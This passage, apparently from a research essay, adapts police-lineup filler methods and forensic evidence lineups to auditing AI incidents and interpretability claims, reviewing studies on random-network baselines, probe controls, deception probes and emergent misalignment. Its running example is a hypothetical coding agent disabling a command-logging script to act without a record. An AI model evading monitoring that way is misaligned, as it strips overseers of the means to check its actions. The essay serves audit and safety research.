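To prevent this, Wells and colleagues advised police to choose fillers who fit the witness's description rather than fillers who look like the suspect. An officer who takes resemblance to the suspect too far ends up with a lineup of nearly identical faces. Most descriptions are vague enough to fit many different faces, such as "a white man in his twenties with short hair", so a witness who remembers the culprit can still recognise him among the fillers.

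Applying the rule takes some judgement. Witnesses tend to leave out whatever seems normal to them, so a witness who saw a clean-shaven man may not mention facial hair. A careless officer may put a clean-shaven suspect among bearded fillers as a result. If other evidence led the police to a suspect who contradicts the description, the fillers should share the suspect's version of the disputed feature. If several witnesses gave different descriptions, each should see a separate lineup, because a flaw in a shared lineup would push them all towards the same wrong answer.

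*Policy and Procedure Recommendations for the Collection and Preservation of Eyewitness Identification* (Wells, Kovera and colleagues, 2020) kept all four of the 1998 recommendations, which cover the choice of fillers, double-blind testing, warning the witness that the culprit may not be there, and recording the witness's confidence at the time. It added five more. Police should interview the witness before the lineup, have evidence against a suspect before putting him in one, video-record the procedure, avoid testing a witness on the same suspect twice, and avoid showing a suspect alone where possible.

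The advice against repeated testing also applies to audits. An auditor who is unhappy with a result might show the same judge the favoured explanation again with new fillers. That explanation would then be the only one to appear in both lists, which would reveal it as the favoured one. The US Supreme Court warned in 1968 about the same flaw in sets of police photographs where one person recurs.

### Should fillers resemble the suspect?

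Many police officers ignore the advice to match fillers to the description. *Optimizing the selection of fillers in police lineups* (Colloff, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) reports that as many as a third of US police departments try to find fillers who look as much like the suspect as possible. Officers who do match the description still have to decide how closely the fillers should resemble the suspect in other ways.

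Luus and Wells argued in 1991 that some variety among the people in a lineup is helpful, an idea that became known as propitious heterogeneity. Carlson, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Lineup fairness*, illustrate it with a lineup of identical siblings, where even a perfect memory of the culprit would be useless. They tested the idea on 100 students with computer-generated faces. When the six faces in a lineup differed in only one feature, such as the nose, students picked someone from 72% of the lineups that didn't contain the face they had seen. The figure fell to 35% when two features differed and 19% when three did.

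Carlson and colleagues then showed 1,965 people a video of a man stealing a purse. When the fillers matched a description of the thief, 57% of people picked him out of one lineup and 58% out of another. When the fillers matched his face, 38% did. The effect on innocent suspects was less consistent. Between 13% and 33% of people picked them from lineups matched to the description, compared with 16% and 17% from lineups matched to the suspect. Overall, matching the description made people better at telling the thief from an innocent suspect. But only one of the face-matched lineups contained the thief, so some of the difference could be due to its particular five fillers.

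Colloff and colleagues made the stronger prediction that the best fillers match the description but otherwise look *unlike* the suspect. They derived it from a simple model in which a face has 20 features, each with five possible settings. The witness remembers all 20 features and describes five. Every face in the lineup matches the culprit on those five, and an innocent face also matches on three of the other 15 by chance, on average, for a total of eight. The culprit matches on all 20. Each feature adds random noise to the witness's sense of recognition, with a combined standard deviation of √20, so the culprit stands out from the fillers by (20 − 8)/√20, or about 2.7 standard deviations.

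If the suspect is guilty and an officer picks fillers who look like him, the fillers might match the culprit on 14 features instead of eight, which would shrink the gap to 1.3 standard deviations. Dissimilar fillers would match on fewer than eight and widen the gap. If the suspect is innocent, resembling him doesn't make a filler look more or less like the real culprit on average. The model therefore predicts that dissimilar fillers will help witnesses identify the guilty at no extra risk to the innocent.

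An experiment with 10,559 people supported the prediction. Dissimilar fillers raised correct identifications by about 10% and left false ones roughly unchanged. In another experiment, with 9,173 people, Colloff and colleagues chose fillers by their similarity to the real thief even when the suspect was innocent, which police cannot do. Dissimilar fillers then made the innocent suspect stand out too, and people became worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. The model also predicts a higher risk for an innocent suspect who looks very like the culprit, but the innocent suspect in these experiments looked only moderately like him.

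McKinley and Peterson (2023), in *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity*, did not find the predicted benefit. Their study was a registered report, and McKinley and Peterson (2022) had published the prediction and method under the same title before collecting data. They used software to measure facial landmarks in tens of thousands of Florida mugshots, and built lineups at four levels of similarity for 406 participants. Participants identified the right person 80% of the time with the least similar fillers and 73% of the time with the most similar. But with the least similar fillers they also picked the innocent suspect more often, 7.8% of the time compared with 3.9%, and they were no better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones.

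The lineups with dissimilar fillers turned out to be unfair, so this is not a clean refutation. When the culprit was absent and participants picked someone from one of these lineups, they chose the innocent suspect 30% of the time, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance. McKinley and Peterson had matched the fillers on race, sex and age group, without using a witness's description. Participants also saw the same photograph twice, which made the task unusually easy. The result is still a useful warning that an officer who looks for dissimilar fillers after only a rough match can easily end up with an unfair lineup.

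Researchers still disagree about how similar fillers should be. Colloff and colleagues quote the concession in the 2020 recommendations that "there is no single strategy or formula for selecting fillers". Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026), in *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?*, read the evidence as mostly favouring dissimilar fillers in lineups that are otherwise fair, with the best level of similarity still unknown. It is also unclear why dissimilar fillers help. One theory is that witnesses notice which features everyone in the lineup shares and give them less weight. Pennekamp and colleagues tracked the eyes of 100 students and found that the students looked no more at the features that differed. This does not rule out the theory, because people could discount a shared feature without looking away from it.

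In an audit, a short summary of the incident serves as the witness's description. Every filler should account for what the summary describes but predict different evidence than the favoured explanation does. A filler that predicts the same evidence is like an identical twin in a lineup, and even a perfect judge couldn't reject it.

Fillers that are very different from the favoured explanation won't protect against choosing it when it is wrong but close to the truth. If a coding agent disabled its monitoring script only because the script was slow, a mistaken suspicion of evasion still fits most of the evidence, and even a careful judge will choose it over the fillers. An innocent suspect who looks like the culprit faces the same risk in a lineup. The auditor has to list close rivals as real candidates rather than as fillers, and test them.

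### Testing a list for fairness

Researchers check the fairness of a lineup with mock witnesses, people who never saw the crime. The mock witnesses read the real witness's description of the culprit, look at the lineup and say which person they think is the suspect. If the lineup is fair, they should do no better than chance.

In 1979, Wells, Leippe and Ostrom proposed measuring the result by functional size, which is the number of mock witnesses divided by the number who pick the suspect. If 10 out of 60 pick the suspect from six faces, the functional size is 60/10 = 6, as it should be for a fair lineup of six. If 30 pick the suspect, it is 60/30 = 2, so the lineup protects an innocent suspect about as well as a fair lineup of two people.

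In a lineup of six, a functional size slightly above or below six means little. With 60 mock witnesses and a fair lineup, 16 or more will pick the suspect about 3% of the time by chance, which gives a functional size of 3.75 or less. A functional size of 4 or 5 is therefore weak evidence of unfairness, while 2 leaves almost no doubt. A very high figure is also a bad sign, because it means the fillers are drawing attention away from the suspect. For example, if only 3 of the 60 pick the suspect, the functional size is 20.

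An auditor can test a list of explanations by giving judges the list and the summary of the incident, but no transcripts, measurements or other evidence, and asking them which explanation the auditor suspects. If half of them pick the suspected one from a list of six, the functional size is 2, and the list needs rewriting.

A low figure may mean that the wording gave the favoured explanation away, or that the explanation is the most likely one, given what people know about AI systems. The second possibility doesn't arise with faces in a lineup. The auditor can distinguish the two by asking another group which explanation they think is *true*. Their answers also provide a baseline for the audit. If 50% choose sabotage without any evidence and 55% choose it after reading the transcripts, the transcripts have contributed very little.

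Language models can serve as inexpensive mock judges, but 60 runs of one model are not equivalent to 60 people because the runs share the model's learned associations. They may all miss a clue that a person would notice, or all react to one that people would ignore. Using several different models and at least a few people would be safer.

A list that passes can still be badly unfair. Carlson and colleagues used a related measure of fairness that runs from 1 to 6 in a six-person lineup. Of the four description-matched lineups with an innocent suspect, the one with the best score, 5.09, produced the most false identifications, with a third of people picking the innocent suspect. The researchers looked at the faces again but didn't find out why. Mock witnesses can detect only unfairness that shows up in the description. Real witnesses also compare the faces with a memory, and the suspect may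 resemble that memory in ways the description left out.

This is especially likely when the police found the suspect by looking for a resemblance. *Face Matching Lineups* (Yuen, 2024) describes the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested for carjacking and robbery in 2023. Facial recognition software had compared an image of the culprit with a database and listed an eight-year-old mugshot of Woodruff as a candidate. She was eight months pregnant, and nothing in the police report indicated that the culprit was pregnant. Anyone who becomes a suspect this way will look like the culprit, guilty or not, and probably more so than fillers chosen from a description.

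Auditors usually arrive at their favoured explanation by reading the transcripts until something seems to fit. If the judges then read the same transcripts, that explanation has an advantage over fillers written from the summary, even if it is wrong. The best remedy is to give the judges new runs of the model that the auditor hadn't seen when forming the explanation.

### Fillers in fingerprint comparison

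A fingerprint examiner normally compares a print from the crime scene with one from the suspect, which is like showing a witness a single photograph. In 2013, Wells, Wilford and Smalarz proposed adding prints known not to match. They called this the forensic filler-control method, and other researchers call it an evidence lineup. Its precursors include a 1987 study by Miller of bias in human hair examination.

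The method should keep news of a suspect's confession from pushing examiners towards the suspect's print, because they don't know which print it is. When they match a filler, the laboratory knows they were wrong, and over many cases it can estimate error rates for a technique or an examiner. Wells, Wilford and Smalarz also expected examiners who learned of their mistakes to become less overconfident.

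The evidence on the first of these claims is encouraging but comes from novices. Quigley-McBride and Wells (2017), in *Filler Samples Neutralize Contextual Bias in Forensic Examination*, described fillers as a way to hide the suspect's sample from people who had heard biasing information. In the full study, published in 2018, fillers neutralised the effect of that information on novices' fingerprint judgements. Quigley-McBride repeated and extended the result in *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* (2020), where fillers again reduced both the influence of the information and the number of false matches to innocent suspects. A further experiment used fillers only when a second person verified a match, and this worked too. An audit team could save much effort in the same way, by building filler lists only for findings it is about to report.

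Kukucka and colleagues tested 43 experienced fingerprint examiners in *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions* (2020). The examiners made fewer correct identifications and gave more "inconclusive" answers when fillers were included. Errors were rare with or without fillers, though the fillers occasionally exposed an otherwise unnoticed error. Experts may have less to gain from fillers than novices, because they make fewer of the errors that fillers expose but still miss more identifications when fillers are used.

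*Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) measured the gains and losses more fully in two experiments. One had 347 undergraduates and the other had 105 forensic science students. Everyone watched a short training video and judged eight crime-scene prints. Half the participants compared each print with a single suspect's print. The others chose between the suspect's print, three fillers and "no match", and if they picked a filler, they learned immediately that it belonged to someone known to be innocent. A computer search had selected the fillers as close non-matches, so they were hard to reject.

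| Answer | Undergraduates, no fillers | Undergraduates, three fillers | Forensic students, no fillers | Forensic students, three fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect's print, when it did match | 67.7% | 38.5% | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| Suspect's print, when it did not match | 35.7% | 13.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% |
| "No match", when the suspect's print did match | 32.3% | 20.7% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| "No match", when it did not match | 64.3% | 26.7% | 70.1% | 37.2% |
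| A filler, when the suspect's print did match | – | 40.8% | – | 35.2% |
| A filler, when it did not match | – | 60.1% | – | 53.1% |

Fillers cut the undergraduates' false matches to innocent suspects by nearly two thirds and their correct matches by more than two fifths, so a match to the suspect became stronger evidence. Without fillers, they were 1.9 times as likely to choose the suspect's print when it matched (67.7%) as when it didn't (35.7%). With fillers, this likelihood ratio rose to 2.9 (38.5% versus 13.2%). Among the forensic students, it rose from 2.2 to 4.6.

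Fillers made "no match" weaker evidence of innocence. Without fillers, the undergraduates were 2.0 times as likely to give this answer when the suspect's print didn't match as when it did, but with fillers they were only 1.3 times as likely. Picking a filler was also slight evidence of innocence, with a ratio of 1.5. An audit that uses fillers will therefore support an accusation better than an acquittal. If the judges choose a filler or "none of these", the auditor shouldn't report that they have cleared the model of the suspected motive.

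Fillers mainly made participants choose the suspect's print less often. In both experiments, the odds of choosing it fell by a similar factor whether or not it matched, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. The stronger evidence of guilt therefore doesn't mean that participants had become better at reading fingerprints. Asking examiners to be stricter might have had some of the same benefit, with fewer wrong answers elsewhere, but neither experiment tested this.

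Even the improved ratio doesn't help much if the initial suspicion was weak. If half of all suspects' prints really match, a match declared by the undergraduates using fillers would be right 74% of the time, but that falls to about a quarter if only one in ten really match. This is why the 2020 recommendation to have evidence before putting someone in a lineup is important, and it also applies to an auditor who runs every passing suspicion past a panel of judges.

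Fillers increased overconfidence, which researchers had hoped they would reduce. Without fillers, the undergraduates' average confidence in a match was less than one percentage point above their accuracy. With fillers, it was 28 points above. The forensic students went from 5 points underconfident to 28 points overconfident. These figures imply that average confidence stayed between about 60% and 70% in all four groups, while accuracy with fillers fell from 65% to 34% among undergraduates and from 69% to 42% among forensic students. The accuracy figures count choosing a filler as a false match only when the suspect's print didn't match.

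Participants picked fillers in about half of the trials and were told each time they did, yet their confidence didn't track their accuracy any better as the trials went on. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* suggests that the task had become harder, and people are known to be more overconfident about hard tasks than easy ones. Eight trials may also have been too few to learn from. Because of a programming error, the two groups saw slightly different instructions for rating their confidence, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

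Among matches to the suspect, high confidence was a better sign of accuracy when fillers were used. Undergraduates who were at least 91% confident that the suspect's print matched were right 92.6% of the time with fillers and 75.3% without. The figures for forensic students were 91.7% and 66.7%, but that group was smaller and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the overconfidence came from people who had confidently matched a filler, and a laboratory would have discarded those answers.

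Almost none of the participants in these experiments had worked as fingerprint examiners, and they weren't allowed to answer "inconclusive", which the experts in Kukucka's study often did. The percentages probably don't carry over to professionals, let alone to people reading a model's chain of thought. But the loss of correct matches appeared among both experts and students, so an auditor should expect it too.

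The 2025 study proposes some ways to recover the lost information about innocence. Examiners could rank all the prints, or state their confidence that each one does or doesn't match. In an audit, judges could rate every explanation separately before choosing one, so that even a judge who picks a filler will have rated the favoured explanation. Guyll and Madon have suggested replacing the fillers with a second pair of prints that has a known answer, without telling the examiner which pair came from the case. This would keep each comparison as easy as it is now, but nobody had tested it when the 2025 study appeared.

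### Estimating the suspect's risk from filler choices

An innocent suspect may be less likely to be picked than the average filler. In the 2025 study, undergraduates picked a filler in 60.1% of the trials where the suspect's print didn't match, or about 20% for each of the three fillers. They picked the innocent suspect's print in only 13.2% of those trials, so using the average filler rate to estimate the suspect's risk would have overestimated it by about half.

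In other experiments the error goes the other way, as the same calculation shows.

| Experiment | Innocent suspect picked | Average for each filler |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 study, undergraduates | 13.2% | 20.0% |
| 2025 study, forensic students | 9.7% | 17.7% |
| McKinley and Peterson, least similar fillers | 7.8% | 3.6% |
| Carlson and colleagues, lineup with the 5.09 fairness score | 33.5% | 4.2% |

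In the last row, the innocent suspect's risk was eight times that of a filler. An investigator who saw only the filler choices would have thought the lineup fairly safe.

In Yuen's study, participants compared a face in a crime video either with one suspect's photograph or with a lineup of six. The lineup gave more accurate identifications of suspects only on the assumption that an innocent suspect's risk of being picked was equal to chance. One common estimate of that risk divides all the wrong picks by the number of people in the lineup. A more cautious estimate divides them by the number of people who attracted a reasonable share of the picks, since a filler whom nobody would choose does not protect an innocent suspect.

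An auditor can use the filler rate to compare judges or to notice that a panel is mostly guessing, but shouldn't report it as the probability that the finding is wrong. Estimating that probability requires cases in which the favoured explanation itself is known to be false.

### Writing filler explanations

Suppose an auditor writes this summary of an incident: "A coding agent, asked to make a set of tests run faster, disabled a script that logged its commands." The table below shows what a list for the judges might look like, though they would not see the second and third columns.

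| The agent disabled the script in order to... | Role | How the auditor knows |
|---|---|---|
| run commands without leaving a record | Favoured explanation | Not known |
| obey an instruction to remove anything slow | Serious rival | Not known |
| free the memory that the script had used up | Filler | Machine records show that it used almost none |
| follow a clean-up rule in its settings | Filler | The settings contain no such rule |
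| act on another agent's warning that the script was damaging files | Filler | No other agent was running |

All five explanations should be about equally plausible to someone who has read only the summary. Nobody would choose a filler such as "a cosmic ray struck the computer", so it would neither draw guesses away from the favoured explanation nor expose a careless judge. Ideally, the person who writes the fillers knows the summary but not the favoured explanation. Similarly, Carlson and colleagues had assistants choose fillers from a description of the thief, whom they had never seen. The auditor can then measure the functional size and replace any filler that hardly anyone picks.

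The explanations should also be equally detailed. By the time judges see the list, the auditor may have spent days on the favoured explanation and be able to name the exact file and command involved. With that detail included, it would look like the only explanation anybody had investigated when listed beside three vague fillers. Cutting it down to the level of the summary is usually easier than inventing matching detail for the others.

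A filler has to be false, which is hard to establish for motives. The auditor can check whether the script used up memory, but can't easily rule out that the agent *believed* it did. The fillers in the table therefore refer to facts that the auditor can check in the records. A suspected cause isn't necessarily false just because the behaviour stays the same when it is removed. In the funding-email experiment, this test would have missed the company's location, which was a real cause, so an auditor who had used it as a filler would have marked a correct answer wrong. For a finding about training data, documents that the developer never used in training make safe fillers. For a finding about a component, researchers can use random networks or matched controls.

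The evidence must also be enough for a careful judge to reject the filler. If the agent was following a clean-up rule, it should also have disabled similar scripts, and the judges need to see enough of its actions to notice that it didn't. Otherwise, choosing the filler would be a reasonable mistake, and the auditor would learn nothing about the judge.

Finally, the wording shouldn't reveal which explanation the auditor favours. In the table, every explanation completes the same sentence and gives the agent a purpose. If the favoured explanation were the only one to mention a purpose, or the only one in the auditor's technical vocabulary, it would stand out like a suspect photographed from a different angle. One person should edit the whole list into a single style, and a script can shuffle the order. Instructions can also bias the choice. Wells and colleagues cite six studies of lineups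 without the culprit, in which 78% of witnesses picked someone after biased instructions, compared with 39% after neutral ones. Before the judges see the list, they should therefore read that the true explanation may not be on it, and they should be able to answer "none of these".

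## Controls known to be false in interpretability work

To write a filler (a claim known to be false) about an agent's purpose, the auditor has to find records that rule it out. Findings based on measurements inside a model are often easier to check, because the auditor can build a case where the finding can't be true and run the same analysis on it. If the analysis still produces the finding, that counts as choosing a filler.

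| Attribution finding | Filler | Why it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training taught the network a concept | The same network with random weights | It has learned nothing |
| The network's activity encodes a property | A probe trained on meaningless labels | The labels encode no such property |
| This component causes the behaviour | Random components of similar size and activity | Chance picked them |
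| This probe detects dishonesty | Honest text that sounds deceptive | The model isn't misleading anyone |
| Malicious training data caused the misbehaviour | A model trained on harmless but odd data | Its data contained nothing malicious |

The third filler is weaker than the others. A component picked by chance may happen to matter, so the auditor needs many of them.

### Networks that have learned nothing

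Random networks became a well-known control in 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues used them to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, and some methods still produced convincing maps, which could hardly have explained what the network had learned. This check is now common advice. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tell auditors to look for tests against random models, scrambled labels or shuffled weights.

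*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar failures from most branches of the field. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because it didn't correct for the number of spots tested. For their own version of the salmon test, Méloux and colleagues gave BERT, an early language model from Google, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A simple probe could tell from the model's activity, better than chance, which sentences were positive.

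Even a random network produces different activity for different words, so a probe can learn that one pattern goes with "superb" and another with "dreadful". The probe can therefore read sentiment from the activity, but the claim that the network has learned to represent sentiment is false.

To test that claim, Méloux and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the real BERT and on 20 copies with fresh random weights. If *m* of *B* random copies do at least as well as the real model, the p-value is (1 + *m*)/(*B* + 1). With 20 copies, the p-value can't go below 1/21, or 4.8%, so a layer passes the usual 5% threshold only if the real model beats every copy there.

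Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than random guessing, but none passed this test. When the probes had to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers passed. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since a single copy that scores well by chance is enough to fail a layer, and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. An auditor with enough compute should use 200 copies.

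### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

Researchers often score a sparse autoencoder's features by how well a language model can describe them. One model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description. Another model then uses the description to distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that don't.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with autoencoders trained on versions of the same models with random weights. Their automated interpretability scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. The scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues fed the trained model random noise in place of words, so the method doesn't give high scores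 to everything.

Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words at every depth, while those in the trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. A description such as "responds to the word *however*" can therefore be accurate even if it is no evidence of what the network has learned.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. Each feature in an autoencoder has a direction, which is the pattern it adds to the reconstruction, and a rule for when it is active. One baseline kept the directions fixed at their random starting values, and another let them move only a short way from those values. Korznikov and colleagues tested both baselines on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

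| Measure | Fully trained | Directions kept near random start | Directions fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Success at editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 |

Descriptions were almost as accurate for the near-random autoencoder (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90), where guessing would score 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard measures are not enough to establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

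The near-tie comes mostly from the baseline whose directions could move, which isn't very random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, but a direction that stays at 0.8 can still have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with some new, useful direction learned in training. This baseline is therefore a partly trained autoencoder, and as a filler it may be partly right. The version with fixed directions is a cleaner filler, and the trained autoencoder clearly beat it on both measures in the table.

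Even the fixed version matched the trained one on a third measure, how accurately a single feature identifies a concept such as positive sentiment. Both scored 0.70 at one setting. Among 73,728 features, some will track almost any given concept by chance. An auditor who searches a large dictionary for a "deception feature" should therefore expect to find one, and should run the same search on a random dictionary to see how well a chance match can score.

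Ordinary training may also leave many features close to where they began. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, which are similar to autoencoders but learn to reproduce a layer's computation instead of its activations. Features that matched a single neuron in the model had moved far from their random starting points, while the others still had a median similarity of 0.48 to theirs.

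Some methods pass the random-network test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 features directly in a model's activity, without training a second network. In untrained versions of three models, the same procedure found none of the features in two models and 11 in the third, though it was tested on only one random copy of each model.

### Probes, meaningless labels and honest lies

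A probe can score well because it is powerful enough to learn the task by itself. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3, and trained a probe to predict the labels. The probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. They subtracted the accuracy on the control task from the accuracy on the real one and called the difference selectivity.

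Suppose a complex probe gets 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the control task, while a simpler probe gets 94% and 70%. The simpler probe is less accurate but provides better evidence, because its selectivity is 24 points instead of 5.

A probe with high selectivity can still detect a real property of the text other than the intended one. For example, a probe trained to detect lies may have learned to detect false statements, dramatic language or role-play, which tend to accompany lies in the training examples. To check for this, the auditor needs to test the probe on honest text with the same features.

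Gupta and colleagues wrote scenarios in which Meta's Llama 3.3 70B produced falsehoods that weren't meant to fool anyone. They wrote them for two deception probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on the model. One probe was trained on instructions to complete facts truthfully or falsely, and the other on characters with a reason to lie.

| Honest text | How often the probes called it deceptive |
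|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, counterfactuals, an actor reciting a scripted lie | 87% to 100% |
| A medieval peasant's beliefs about the world | 96% for the role-play probe, 4% for the other |
| An alien's account of Earth, a lie translated into Spanish, a lie paraphrased | Below 36% |

These probes would be almost useless for telling a real lie from a recited one. If a probe flags 95% of real lies and 90% of recited ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.06. Gupta and colleagues infer that the probes were responding to role-play, false statements or the general subject of deception. The third row suggests that deceptive content alone isn't enough to trigger them, because translating a lie preserves that content as faithfully as reciting it does.

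Some of these fillers may have been too easy. In one published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so the text contained nothing false for a probe to react to. The auditor should check that the text contains the surface feature it is meant to test before counting a low false-alarm rate in a probe's favour. The experiment also covered only two probes on one model, and better training data might well fix the problem.

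### Random components, matched and in quantity

Removing any part of a network can disrupt it, so researchers who test a suspected component by removing it also need to remove parts they have no reason to suspect.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) has a good example of such a control. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes corrects itself partway through an answer after researchers steer its activations off course. Removing 26 features associated with self-correction cut the self-correction rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. When the researchers instead removed three random sets of 26 features, matched to the first set on how often and how strongly they were active, the rate rose slightly, to 4.2%. This supports the claim that the original features play a special role in self-correction, but with three random sets the p-value can't go below 1/4.

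Matching on activity may not be enough, because removing two equally active sets of features can take away different amounts of information. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) addresses this by adding random features to the control set one at a time until removing them would change the network's activity by about as much as removing the suspected ones.

Adjusting for the size of the change made to a model can reverse a comparison between trained features and a control. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compared the rarest tenth of a trained dictionary's features with equally rare features from an untrained one. Removing the trained features had about 0.7 times as much effect on the model's output as removing the untrained ones. Dividing each effect by the size of the change that caused it raised this ratio to 1.7. Both differences were statistically significant.

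Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, shows why an auditor can learn so little from one random set. Attention heads are components that move information between words, and several methods are meant to find the heads responsible for social bias and switch them off. Alam applied one such method to Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model, using 80 questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. Alam counted an answer as unfair if it picked a group.

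The model gave unfair answers 76.2% of the time normally and 77.5% with the ten suspected "bias heads" switched off. Alam also switched off ten random sets of heads from the same layers. One set broke so many answers that Alam excluded it. With the other nine, the rate ranged from 64.1% to 100%. A researcher who had tested only one of these random sets could have found that switching off the suspected heads gave a rate as much as 22 points lower or 13 points higher than random removal, depending on the set.

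Broken answers can also be mistaken for an improvement. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off one set of attention heads seemed to reduce unfairness by 12.7 points, but 31% of the answers had become impossible to classify. Auditors should count such answers separately, both for the fillers and for the suspected component.

When removing a suspected component changes nothing, the test may be too weak to detect anything. Alam ruled this out by using the same procedure to pick heads associated with *fair* answers. Switching those heads off turned eight fair answers unfair in Qwen and 13 in Llama, and turned no unfair answers fair in either model.

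Alam's control correctly revealed a problem with the bias scores, but Alam first attributed it to the wrong cause. The bias scores had a correlation of −0.95 with control scores based only on answer length, which seemed to show that the "bias heads" were responding to length. The mistake emerged only when Alam ran an experiment that asked directly for long or short answers. Among the short answers, length explained just 1% of the variation in the scores. The wording of the prompt mattered far more, but fairness and the mention of a group were too closely linked in the data to separate their effects.

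### Harmless training data

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and often attribute it to the malice in the examples, though any unusual training might weaken a model's good behaviour. The right control is therefore a model trained on odd but harmless data.

Gupta and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on such data, the first on 5,000 exchanges expressing unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture, and the second on 200 ordinary, correct answers that involved excrement, such as manure or medical stool samples. Each copy answered each of eight open-ended questions 150 times. An AI judge rated 54 of the first copy's 918 coherent answers as misaligned (5.88%), and 47 of the second copy's 1,039 (4.52%).

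Kaczér and colleagues found a misalignment rate of 4.01% after training on misaligned code. Harmless data produced as much misalignment, so this rate gives no reason to blame the malice in the code. The comparison does not undermine a stronger result, though. When Gupta and colleagues scored answers from a model that Kaczér and colleagues had trained on a legal dataset, 32.71% were misaligned, more than five times either rate from harmless data.

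Gupta and colleagues don't give a rate for Llama before any of this training, so we can't tell how much of the 5.88% the odd data caused. The exact figures also depend on the judge. A different judge model, using another scoring rule, put the first rate at 8.02% instead of 3.72%. An auditor who wants to attribute a result to a dataset should therefore score three models with the same procedure: the original, one trained on the suspected data, and one trained on a harmless dataset of similar size and strangeness.

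### Picking the answer from a list

A few interpretability tests work like lineups. In the intruder test, a judge sees several examples that supposedly belong together and one that doesn't, and picks the odd one out. Chang and colleagues used it in 2009 for topic models, which sort the words in a collection of documents into themes. People saw five words from one theme and one intruder, so guessing would succeed one time in six. The same test works for a feature if the judge sees four texts that activate it and one that doesn't, so guessing would succeed one time in five.

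The intruder test doesn't require anyone to write a description of the feature, so a badly worded description can't spoil the result. But a feature that responds to a single word can pass easily because the intruder is obvious, and random networks have many such features. A high score shows that the examples share something, which may be trivial.

Casper and colleagues (2023) ran a test closer to a police lineup. They trained an image classifier to make a specific mistake whenever a trigger, such as a particular patch, appeared in the picture. People then looked at images an interpretability tool produced and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, seven of them wrong. With some tools, people did much better than the 12.5% expected from guessing, but they averaged no more than 50% correct with any tool.

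Adebayo and colleagues (2022) planted flaws in image classifiers and tested whether explanations would reveal them to people who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were mostly ineffective, particularly for flaws that are hard to see, such as a dependence on blurred backgrounds. Some also pointed to a flaw in models that didn't have it. A tool's score on a multiple-choice test therefore probably overstates how much it would help in an open investigation, because real auditors don't have a list of options that includes the right answer.

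### Fillers that are too easy or too hard

An interpretability finding that does no better on a trained network than on a random one is seriously in doubt. Méloux and colleagues call correcting such errors "a very low bar for interpretability". Passing the test shows only that training left some structure in the network, which was already known, so the finding may still be wrong about what the network learned.

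The auditor can make the filler a harder test by removing less of what the model learned. One version keeps the trained word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word as it enters the model) and randomises everything else, which tests whether the later layers add anything. Heap and colleagues included this version in their comparison. For a behaviour that appeared late in training, a better filler is the model from just before the behaviour appeared, which has the same knowledge and language skills. A developer who can retrain the model could also leave out only the suspected data.

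Another option is to repeat the analysis from different random starting points. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activity. A typical feature had a close match in about three quarters of the other autoencoders. Even a feature with a convincing description may fail to recur, so this test can catch errors that description scores miss. It can also reject something real, because the features that failed to recur individually still covered, as a group, much the same region of the model's activity each time. Each autoencoder had divided that region differently.

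A control can also be made so hard that it nearly matches the candidate being tested. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested a steering direction, a pattern that researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour, that was meant to make Qwen3 14B less sycophantic. The direction was the average difference in the model's activity between paired contrasting answers. *SteerCheck* compared it with 320 controls of each of three kinds, adjusting the strength of each so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

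| Filler | Fillers with a larger effect than the real direction | Fillers with a similarity of at least 0.5 to it |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random mix of the model's main patterns of activity | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
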